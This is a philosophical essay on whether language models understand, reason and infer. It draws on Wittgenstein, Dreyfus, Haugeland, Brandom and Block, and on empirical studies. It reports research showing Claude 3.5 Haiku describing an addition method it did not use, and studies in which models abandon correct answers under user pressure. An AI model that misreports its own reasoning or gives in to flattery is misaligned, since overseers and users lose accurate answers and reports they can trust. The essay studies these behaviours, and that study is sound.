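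If understanding needs shared practices, a model trained on human writing is better placed than Wittgenstein's lion. The model can take part in practices that consist largely of exchanging words, such as drafting contracts or correcting proofs, but it has only descriptions of other practices, such as skating or burying the dead. If understanding needs shared reactions, the case is less clear. A model's replies usually match our reactions. For example, it warns people about thin ice and offers condolences. But if nothing excites a model at all, we could not tell from its familiar replies how unlike us it is, whereas the lion's strangeness is at least visible in its behavior.

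Neither reading implies that the lion has no thoughts, or that it shares none of ours. When Schroeder's lion announces its plan, we know exactly what it will do, but we still don't understand the lion itself. The philosopher Constantine Sandis reads Wittgenstein as distinguishing between understanding a person and understanding the meaning of their words. On Schroeder's reading, the lion and its listeners can share a thought even if they are not the same kind of subject.

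In another remark, which bears more directly on machines, Wittgenstein held that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it has sensations, that it sees or is blind, or that it is conscious. He was describing how we use these words, not offering a hypothesis about what causes sensations. We connect the word "pain" with wincing, crying and comforting, and we don't know how to apply it where nothing resembles them. He thought a wriggling fly gives us some basis for applying the word, unlike a stone.

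Wittgenstein made a similar remark about thinking, and a language model is in a stronger position there. It cannot wince, but it objects, explains and corrects itself, and we rely largely on such behavior when we say that someone thinks. He was also describing how people talk, which can change. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now speak that way, but others still contradict them.

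### Skill without rules

The best-known argument that a thinker needs a body comes from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when programmers were still trying to write thinking out as explicit rules. An essay in Aeon illustrates the difficulty with a robot arm that makes coffee in a laboratory but fails in an ordinary kitchen, where too many things might turn out to matter. Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

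1. To understand a situation, a thinker has to pick out what matters in it from countless things that don't.
2. Explicit rules can't do this, because the thinker would need further rules to tell when each rule applies.
3. People do it by skill. Their bodies shape what they can do, and their needs tie their goals together.
4. A computer has neither a body nor needs.
5. Therefore a computer can't understand a situation as people do.

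The fisherman, for example, notices a creak under his boots because he is heavy and doesn't want to drown. He doesn't consider the colour of his gloves and then dismiss it.

The second premise is plausible for hand-written rules, but a neural network learns from examples. By 1992 Dreyfus had accepted that networks avoid the problem with rules, but he argued that a network can generalise from the same examples in many ways, and would generalise as we do only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours. He did not consider a network trained on text by people who already generalise as we do. Their writing shows what they find relevant, so a model can learn to pick out the thickness of the ice and ignore the gloves without ever having been cold. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine can't recognise what matters, but it doesn't show that the machine recognises it in the way the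 fisherman does. The fourth premise is also less secure now that some models control robots, although the robots still have no needs like hunger.

Differences between people's bodies also give some idea of how much of a body a thinker needs. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman of sixty called Madeleine, who was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands. She couldn't read Braille and had learned from recordings and people who read to her, yet Sacks found her eloquent and very well read. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat took her as evidence that a mind needs hardly any body. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that could move around in the world. That is true, but her case shows that the skills understanding depends on cannot be seeing, walking or grasping.

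The most closely studied case is what blind people know about colour. In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a blind man who decided after much study that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born blind responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which blind participants had great difficulty sorting animals by colour. The two findings are compatible, since someone can know how colours relate to one another without knowing which animals are grey.

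So a person can think about colour without sight. But blind people can still draw on touch, hearing and the rest of their bodies, as Yang and colleagues stress, whereas a model that takes in only text has no senses. The example of blind people shows that a thinker can do without any one sense, and perhaps several, but not without all of them.

### Whether anything has to matter

Dreyfus mentioned needs as well as bodies, and the philosopher John Haugeland made them central. In 1979 he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". His argument can be put like this:

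1. To understand what people say, a hearer has to grasp what is at stake in it, such as someone's pride or life.
2. Only a being for whom something is at stake can grasp this.
3. Nothing is at stake for a computer.
4. Therefore a computer doesn't understand what people say.

Suppose a man says, "I told my brother the ice would hold." A hearer who knew all about ice but had never cared about anyone might not realize that the man was confessing, and take this for a remark about ice.

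A current language model would probably recognise the confession, which casts doubt on the second premise. So does the fact that people can understand concerns they don't share. A historian can explain why a nobleman felt bound to fight a duel without sharing his sense of honour. A defender of Haugeland can reply that the historian cares about other things and draws on those to understand the nobleman. No human example can rule this out, because every human cares about something.

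Many philosophers and scientists accept the third premise. Cappelen and Dever say that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires, although these systems serve ours. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad told a chatbot that its fluency came from the words of countless people with experience of the world, and from the structure of language, rather than from anything that "matters" to it. He had suggested in *Language writ large* (2025) that constraints built into language at a large scale may explain much of what language models can do.

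If Harnad is right, a system can respond appropriately to what is at stake without caring about it. Haugeland would then have to say what else grasping the stakes requires. If it requires feeling something, his argument depends on whether machines could be conscious.

A functionalist might instead question the third premise by arguing that something matters to a system if the system keeps working towards it and gives up other things for it. A model carrying out a long task does something like this. But it usually gets the goal from whoever set the task and stops pursuing it when the task ends, whereas the fisherman will always need to stay warm.

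Haugeland later extended the argument to plain matters of fact. He held that to have beliefs about the world, one must be committed to getting it right and so be unwilling to accept contradictions. If so, a machine that didn't care about the truth couldn't have beliefs even about how thick the ice is. This standard is demanding, though, since people often shrug when someone points out a contradiction in their beliefs, and we don't conclude that they never held those beliefs.

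### Owing reasons

A third argument has less to do with bodies than with a way of life in which people ask each other for reasons. It derives from Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote in 1956 that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. John McDowell and Robert Brandom developed this into an account of concepts. Brandom's standard example is a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who says "red" may respond to exactly the same things, but she can also use the word to support one claim and to challenge another. Applied to machines, the argument is:

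1. To have a concept is to be able to make judgements with it.
2. To make a judgement is to commit oneself to it, so that others may ask for reasons and one must either give some or take the judgement back.
3. A machine can't commit itself to anything.
4. Therefore a machine has no concepts.

Unlike the parrot, a language model can explain why two inches of ice is too thin, and it can withdraw the warning when someone corrects the figure to six. But the ability to give reasons does not by itself create an obligation to give them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Anyone could understand the chatbot's statement and see that it was false, but demanding that the chatbot make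 amends would have been pointless.

The best reply comes from Brandom's own account, which treats a commitment as a social standing. Speakers keep track of what each of them has asserted and hold one another to it. Parents treat a toddler's "because" as a reason long before she can defend it, and she gradually becomes able to. People could treat a machine the same way if it remembered what it had asserted and acted accordingly. A model that contradicts itself in the next conversation is a poor candidate, though a lasting memory would make it a better one. Awkwardly, whether a machine has the concept of ice would then depend partly on how we treat it.

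One can also reject the second premise. A dog that barks up a tree seems to think that the cat is up there, though it isn't answerable to anyone for thinking so. If the dog has even a simple concept of a cat, then having concepts doesn't require being answerable for them.

### A test with word ratings

Psychologists have a related view, called grounded cognition, on which concepts get their meaning partly from perception, action and people's situations. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) points out that this view doesn't limit grounding to the body. Researchers disagree about how much grounding matters to human concepts. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) concludes that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically disqualify language models as models of the mind. But if grounding matters, a system that learned only from text should know less about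 the parts of a concept that come from the senses and from action.

Xu and colleagues tested this in *Nature Human Behaviour* with two existing sets of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, someone might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

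Xu and colleagues gave the instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They used 4,442 words for the senses and actions and 5,553 for the other qualities, and ran each model four times. When they asked how far a model experienced something, the reply was that it had no body, so they had to change the instruction to ask how far "human beings" experience it. The ratings therefore reflect a model's information about human experience and don't show whether it has any experience of its own.

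For each scale, they then compared how well a model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with each other. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| What the words were rated for | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seven other qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Six senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Actions with five body parts | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

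The models did worst on action, as the theory predicts, but for GPT-4 the boundary is not sharp. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings about as well for hand actions (0.66) as for excitement (0.64). The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.93 for pleasantness.

Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini improved most over the text-only models on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. The companies probably changed much else between the models and disclosed little of it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

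Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison, between text models and versions of the same models to which developers had added vision. Their 1,400 questions included whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Across four such pairs, adding vision raised the score by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The best model of any kind answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for people.

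Newer models have closed much of the gap with people in rating how words relate to the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns. On the sensory scales, the ratings of the six best models overall correlated with human ratings at 0.84 to 0.89. Qwen3 8B, a small text model, reached 0.81, while the version of the same size with vision reached only 0.30, so images do not explain the result. People who write about lemons have usually tasted one, and the high correlations could be explained if language already contains a great deal of sensory information, a possibility that Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*.

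Movement is still a weakness. The same six models scored between 0.12 and 0.58 on the only scale for it, while Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, scored 0.69. None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why some scored so much lower than others.

The human ratings may be part of the problem. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, asked people to rate words in sentences, which made clear whether "table" meant furniture or a grid of data. The correlation between one person's ratings and everyone else's was about 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.5 for actions, and no model can closely match people who disagree with each other. This disagreement can't fully explain Xu and colleagues' result, however, because they compared the models with the level of agreement between people.

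Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, reduced the gap without giving a model a body. They trained GPT-4o mini further on human ratings of English words, and the correlation between how it and people arranged words by sense and action rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone even improved its arrangement of English words by action, from 0.11 to 0.35. But when they wrote the training data as questions and answers, the model's ratings hardly improved. It may have learned more about how people fill in rating scales than about the things they were rating.

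Models can report how much emotion people connect with a word, but they mention emotion less than people do when nobody asks about it. Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. The models listed more associated words than people had, but fewer emotions and inner states. No model's pattern of answers correlated above 0.38 with the human pattern, although two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The people had answered in German and the models in English, but a second experiment with English speakers found a similar gap.

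### Which concepts remain out of reach

The case for a body is strongest for concepts that partly consist in being able to recognise or do something. A text-only model can't tell scarlet from crimson by looking, and it can't have a skater's sense of when the ice is about to break. A machine with cameras and legs could acquire at least the ability to recognise and respond, so these limits don't apply to all machines. Two thinkers can also share a thought when only one of them has the relevant ability. A blind woman and her sighted sister can both think that the post box is red, although only the sister could pick it out by its colour.

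Concepts such as shame and grief are harder to judge. A model can apply them correctly and explain them at length, but if Haugeland was right, it doesn't fully understand them unless something matters to it. Nobody has shown that this is impossible for a machine. If the argument from reasons is sound, a machine can't have any concept, even that of a prime number, as long as nobody can hold it to what it asserts.

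A thinker can understand that ice is too thin to walk on without having a body or being afraid of drowning, because the thought relates the strength of the ice to the weight of a body. A fisherman knows much more about thin ice, including how it sounds and how his stomach drops when it cracks, but neither he nor a machine would need that knowledge to think that two inches won't hold him.

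## Whether a machine must reason as we do

A machine might conclude that two inches of ice won't hold a fisherman, but reach that conclusion through reasoning no fisherman would use. Whether it would then be thinking as people do depends on how closely its reasoning must match theirs to count as the same kind of thinking.

### The Martian and the cash register

In 1980 David Lewis imagined a Martian who feels pain although his mind is hydraulic and has no neurons. When someone pinches his skin, many small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, which makes him groan, writhe and try to stop the pinching. Lewis thought that any credible theory of mind must allow that the Martian is in pain, and functionalism does allow this.

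In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) applies Lewis's view to AI. Sekatskaya accepts that much of human thinking, including what we notice and which goals we pursue, probably depends on our physiology, but calls it "pure speciesism" to demand these features of every thinker.

If Lewis is right about the Martian, two minds can match without having the same physical parts. But the case doesn't show how much else has to match. The role of pain specifies what causes pain and what pain leads to, but not what happens in between. When we compare ways of thinking, much of what we want to compare is what happens in between.

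The neuroscientist David Marr held in his 1982 book on vision that we can describe any system that processes information at three levels: the task it performs, the method it uses and the physical parts that execute it. One of his examples was a cash register. Its task is addition, its method may be to add digits from right to left and carry, and its parts are wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper may use the same method with different parts. A register that counted up one penny at a time would perform the same task by a different method.

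### How one model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that respond to something recognisable, and worked out which features made others more active. They found two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
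- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together give the answer. In the schoolbook method, 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 is carried to the tens column. Neither path does this. The carry is unnecessary because the estimate already uses both numbers in full, and it only has to fall within five of the true sum.

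When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, however, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They think it learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition by another, from explanations that people had written. (Whether a model's written reasoning is generally a good guide to its real process is a larger question.)

The model does the same task as a person adding numbers, but its physical parts are plainly different. Whether it uses the same method depends on how finely one describes the method. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. A shopkeeper who guesses "ninety-something" and sees that the sum must end in 5 does nearly the same as the model. But schools don't teach this as the regular way to add, and a person would probably guess first and find the last digit afterwards.

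A reasonable standard for whether a machine reasons as we do is the amount of variation we already accept among people. The arithmetic experiment showed that people add in several ways. By that standard, the model's method is unusual, but it still adds much as people do.

Differences in method matter more when they lead to different mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. A system that combined the last digit with an estimate would also get 85 if its estimate dropped to 89, but it would get 105 if its estimate rose to 101, which no forgotten carry could produce. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a tiny network that added five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through four columns. A pupil who understands carrying can follow the 1 through any number of columns.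 The network gave the same answers as such a pupil on most sums, but its rare failures showed that it had learned something narrower than the rule.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same piece of arithmetic in very different settings, as we would expect of someone who can add. Its feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the end of an astronomical observation that had begun at minute 6, after earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active again when the model completed the publication year of a journal article from the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

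### The argument from rationality

A pocket calculator also adds, and few people would say that it thinks. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that language models don't think either:

1. If a language model thinks, it is rational.
2. If a language model thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore it does not think.

Both premises can be true of something that doesn't think, though they may look contradictory. Stoljar and Zhang define a rational thinker as one that makes correct inferences in most cases. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

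The first premise therefore allows for the many mistakes that psychologists have documented in human reasoning. Stoljar and Zhang support the premise by imagining something whose beliefs never supported its conclusions. They think it would be better to suppose that it isn't a thinker than that it is a thinker who always reasons badly. Davidson's principle of charity rests on a similar idea.

The second premise concerns the beliefs a model would reason from, if it had any. Stoljar and Zhang think these would be about statistical patterns among tokens. In the lake example, the model would start from something like "After these words, 'thin' is the most likely next word" and conclude that the ice is too thin. This confuses a word with what it stands for, like concluding that Boston is small because "Boston" has only six letters. If the model's conclusion is also about words, the inference may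 be correct, but then the model is reasoning only about words.

This defence of the second premise is open to doubt, because facts about words can support conclusions about the world. If nearly everyone who writes about two inches of ice calls it too thin to walk on, that is good evidence that the ice is too thin, and a newcomer to Minnesota could sensibly rely on it. It is also unclear why a model's beliefs would have to be about tokens. Inferring this from how pretraining works would repeat the redescription fallacy. And if a model's words can get their reference from ours, a user who types "The ice is two inches thick" gives the model a premise about ice.

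The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives another argument against the rationality of language models. His paper *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that predicts the next word will give incoherent probabilities when asked about the world. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the ice will hold and a 60% chance that it won't. Anyone who bet by these figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the ice holds and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. But people's probabilities are often incoherent too, and Stoljar and Zhang require only that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, so a model could meet their standard while falling short of Goldstein's ideal.

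Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the first premise. They say that an irrational thing makes incorrect inferences, that anything that makes incorrect inferences makes inferences, and that anything that makes inferences thinks. An irrational language model would therefore be a thinker. The second step needs some defence because adding an adjective to a noun sometimes describes something the noun doesn't apply to. Kosher bacon, as they point out, isn't bacon. But a teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect isn't denying that the pupil made one.

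This is right about individual mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang can accept it. They can agree that anything that reasons badly is still thinking, yet doubt that anything could reason badly every time. We may count a pupil's wrong inference as an inference partly because the pupil gets others right. Refuting the first premise requires a thinker who always reasons badly or one who makes no inferences at all.

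### What makes a step an inference

Whether a thinker could always be wrong depends on what an inference is. Gottlieb and colleagues consider three accounts and argue that all of them allow bad inferences.

Paul Boghossian holds that people infer something when they take their premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason. For example, a fisherman measures the ice and takes his measurement, together with the rule that ice should be at least four inches thick, to show that the ice is too thin. He needn't think about his own thoughts to do this, but he is responsible for the inference, and we can criticise him if he reasons badly. Someone can take a premise to support a conclusion when it doesn't. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to seeing a straight stick as bent, which is still seeing the stick.

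On this account, the addition example gives little reason to say that the model infers. The model's explanation presents the carried 1 as part of the reason for its answer, 95, but the model didn't use the 1 to produce that answer. If the model took anything to support 95, we can't learn what it was from the explanation.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum don't require thinkers to take anything as support. On their account, a step from one thought to another is an inference if it meets three conditions:

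- The thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, much as sentences do.
- A rule built into the mind leads from thoughts with one structure to thoughts with another.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

One such rule leads from "If it is F, it is G" and "It is F" to "It is G". It works for ice and soup alike, because it depends only on how the parts are arranged. A mind could also have a bad rule built in. It might go from "If it is F, it is G" and "It is G" to "It is F". Given that frozen lakes are cold and that this lake is cold, it would then conclude that this lake is frozen.

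If a mind had only that rule, we would have little reason to translate its word "if" as "if", which would make it look like a thinker who is always wrong. If we translated the word as "only if", the first premise would become "It is G only if it is F", and every inference the mind made by the rule would be correct. This second translation is more charitable, which is a reason to prefer it, so the example does little to refute Stoljar and Zhang.

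It is uncertain whether language models have the structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that the networks don't use variables like F and G and have only a limited ability to recombine the parts of what they represent. Structured thoughts wouldn't be enough for reasoning, because a mind could associate one such thought with another without using their structure. The feature for 6 + 9 is an intermediate case. It is somewhat like a rule because it responds to the last digits of numbers, whatever they measure, but it is a table entry for two particular digits and has no variables.

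Cameron Buckner, who is sceptical of any sharp line between association and inference, gives the least demanding account of inference. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but in his example the lions on a game reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. When a lioness sees a giraffe there, she judges that the situation is like the earlier safe ones and attacks. Buckner counts this as an inference because she interprets the same sight differently in different contexts. If the sand is too shallow and the giraffe kicks her, she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

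There is a good case that language models infer in Buckner's sense. They treat a word such as "bat" differently in different contexts, and what they do next depends on that difference. On his account, showing that a model associates wouldn't rule out that it infers.

### Thinking by association alone

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think, only associate. Such a model would be a better counterexample to the first premise, because it would think without making good or bad inferences. People associate too. When someone hears "unscrupulous" and lawyers come to mind, we would say the word made them think of lawyers, though they may not have inferred anything.

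In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Seeing a hole in the ice and concluding that a fisherman has been there is an example. They argue that models generate text from learned associations, and that the text looks like abduction because the human writing in the training data contains patterns of reasoning. This is a plausible account of where the patterns came from, but people also learn patterns of reasoning from other people, and we don't conclude that they only appear to reason.

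Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test to distinguish association from inference. If conditioning can directly change a step from one thought to another but reasons can't, the step is probably an association. Suppose a man eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. From then on its smell makes him feel sick. Telling him that someone had poisoned that particular fish won't help. He might lose the association by smelling lutefisk many times without being ill, which psychologists call extinction, or through counterconditioning, in which something pleasant repeatedly accompanies the smell.

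They then go through the ways in which people change what a language model does:

- **Further pretraining** is a form of extinction. A model that has seen only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link fades.
- **Training on human ratings** is a form of counterconditioning. If people give low ratings to "That's a stupid question", the model stops producing it.
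- **Changing a setting** doesn't act on any particular step. One setting, called temperature, controls how often the program selects less likely tokens. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to an electrode that makes you think of food whenever you do mathematics.
- **Conversation** looks like a way of giving the model reasons, but they argue that it isn't one.

They argue that a user's message can't be a model's reason for anything, because people act for a reason only if they believe it, and a model can't come to believe what a user types. They say its beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

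This argument assumes that only stored beliefs matter. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a model's momentary judgements could be its activations, which do change during a conversation. Henry Molaison, an American patient, could hardly form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation. If someone had told him that the ice was six inches thick, not two, he could have changed his mind for that reason, even if he soon forgot the conversation.

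One could also defend their conclusion by saying that a message changes the model's starting point but none of its steps. The model would still go from "two inches" to "too thin", but now it starts from "six inches". But the fisherman also applies his old rule to a new figure when he measures again and finds six inches, and we have no doubt that he is making an inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that some of what happens in conversation doesn't look like conditioning. If a user gives a model the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, then asks what goes with 4, it can answer 9, as though it had worked out the rule y = 2x + 1. But they argue that conversation can't settle whether models infer, because we can't say whether a message changed a model rationally unless we already know whether the model infers. That seems too strict, since we can at least compare how models respond to good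 reasons, bad reasons and no reasons.

### What makes a model change its answer

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, made such a comparison with four small models. When a model had answered correctly, they applied pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. In some trials they presented the note as the user's own opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions:

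| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note | Wrong answers corrected after the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models changed their answers under pressure more often than in response to evidence. Qwen3 8B did much better. On mathematical problems, it dropped only 3.9% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 67.3% of its wrong ones after seeing a worked solution. The man with the lutefisk shows no comparable sensitivity to what people tell him.

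Ma and colleagues also found that training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. In one case, Llama 3.1 gave way to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors after a note 54 points less often. These side effects suggest that the models don't separate evidence from pressure very well. Many of the same neurons and attention heads were involved in changing answers under pressure and in response to evidence, but that alone doesn't show that a model can't tell the two apart, since any system that changes its answers needs some parts to do so.

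A model might also correct itself by copying the answer from the note. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) looked at 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking repeatedly corrected two of the errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. In another test with retrieved text, a sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of such errors, while a sentence without it corrected at most 12%.

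For trivia questions, this is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Nobody can work out who wrote a violin concerto from a sentence that doesn't name the composer, and accepting what someone tells you can be reasonable. More troublingly, plausible wrong answers also led the models to change their answers, often from correct ones.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, with their reasoning modes switched off, by showing them an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned its correct answer 97.3% of the time, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Qwen3.5 35B 17.5%. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than single-sentence ones. A clever argument can mislead a rational thinker, so some changes are to be expected, but a model that changes its answer 97% of the time can hardly be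 weighing the arguments.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which the quality of the argument made some difference. Models adopted another model's wrong answer in 64% of cases when they saw only the answer, 78% when invalid reasoning came with it, and 87% when the reasoning was wrong but specific to the question. So the models responded to text that merely looked like reasoning, and responded more to reasoning that addressed the question. But the messages also got longer at each step, which may account for part of the increase.

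Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used models as judges in 15 difficult legal cases. In one test, two copies of the same model argued against each other, and only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. This suggests the judges responded to legal content as well as style.

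The models also responded to their own earlier decisions, which are not legal reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it was given an argument for the other side, and in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 showed a smaller effect in the opposite direction, changing its decision in 17% of trials without the earlier decision and 11% with it.

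These experiments do not fit well with either pure association or good reasoning. Evidence often changes a model's answer without any retraining, but so do bare suggestions and text that merely looks like an argument. People also give in to pressure and bad arguments, which is why Stoljar and Zhang set their standard at most cases rather than all. The larger models were generally harder to mislead, and the better results, such as those of Qwen3 8B on mathematics, are what one would expect from a system that responds to reasons at least some of the time.

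### The machine-found proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives a more demanding test, because a proof requires every step to be right. OpenAI's agents produced a Navier–Stokes proof that a computer checked in Lean, so every line follows from the premises and earlier lines. If the system had beliefs corresponding to those lines, its beliefs repeatedly entailed its conclusions. That is very hard to reconcile with Stoljar and Zhang's second premise, at least for mathematics. Even if the beliefs were only about symbols, as they could reply, the inferences would still be correct, because Lean's rules apply to symbols.

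They might answer that the checker, not the model, ensured that the proof was correct. A program that typed at random and kept only what Lean accepted would also produce only correct proofs, but it would almost never find an interesting one. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible lines of just 50 characters. The model must have been much better than chance at finding steps that follow. It also can't have worked like Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list, unless someone had already stored the proof.

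The proof is less decisive against Gottlieb and colleagues. Mathematicians often get an idea from a resemblance to another problem and then check whether it works. Perhaps the agents only made such associations and the checker did the inferring.

Gottlieb and colleagues also warn against assuming that whoever performs a task requiring inference must be making the inferences. They give the example of seeing. The light that reaches our eyes could come from many scenes, and the visual system has to settle on one, which takes something like inference. But when the fisherman sees the lake, a part of him does this, and he doesn't infer anything himself. They apply this point to models that play chess or write code. It applies to proofs as well, since a part of the system might make the inferences even if the thinker doesn't.

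Written proofs differ from vision, however, because a system can inspect and correct the steps it writes. We can't do this with the steps our visual system takes, and a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows that it's straight. A model that writes out a proof receives its earlier lines as input for the later ones, so it can go back to a faulty line, replace it and rework whatever depended on it. When a person works like this, we say that the person is making inferences.

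It is harder to say which thinker would be making the inferences in the Navier–Stokes case. Thousands of agents worked on the problem, and perhaps none of them went through the whole argument. If they used the proof checker Lean during the search, it was part of the system that found the proof, and that system might have made inferences even if each agent only made associations. Large teams of human mathematicians also divide up proofs, but each member can make inferences alone. A single model that found a new proof without a checker would therefore be better evidence that a language model can infer.

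People can share the agents' result even if the agents didn't reach it by a human method. A proof supports its conclusion regardless of how anyone found it, and a mathematician who follows each line can accept the conclusion for the reasons the proof gives. The agents themselves may not believe it for those reasons.

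## Whether human-like behaviour is evidence of human-like thought

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced what a team of mathematicians might have produced, but it is uncertain whether the agents reasoned their way to it. We seldom have this doubt about people. The fisherman assumes that another angler thinks because she talks and acts much as he does. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1992 passage in which Stevan Harnad argued that we wouldn't need to meet a lifelong pen pal to infer that they had a mind. He thought that if a machine wrote equally good letters, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it was a machine. That is fair if the machine's letters are as good evidence of a mind as the person's.

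### A machine that contains every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass any hour-long version of Turing's test without thinking. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations of that length is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every one in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. To give the machine a definite personality, they choose the replies his Aunt Bertha might give. The machine then works like this:

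1. The judge types a sentence, such as "Would you walk on two inches of ice?"
2. The machine finds all the conversations in its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and outputs its second sentence, perhaps "Not with my hips, dear."
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one and outputs its fourth sentence, and so on.

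Block says that a machine that only looks up stored replies "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knew the method would take the games as evidence of Jones's brilliance, however good the moves were. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. He excludes only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, and accepts that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be intelligent.

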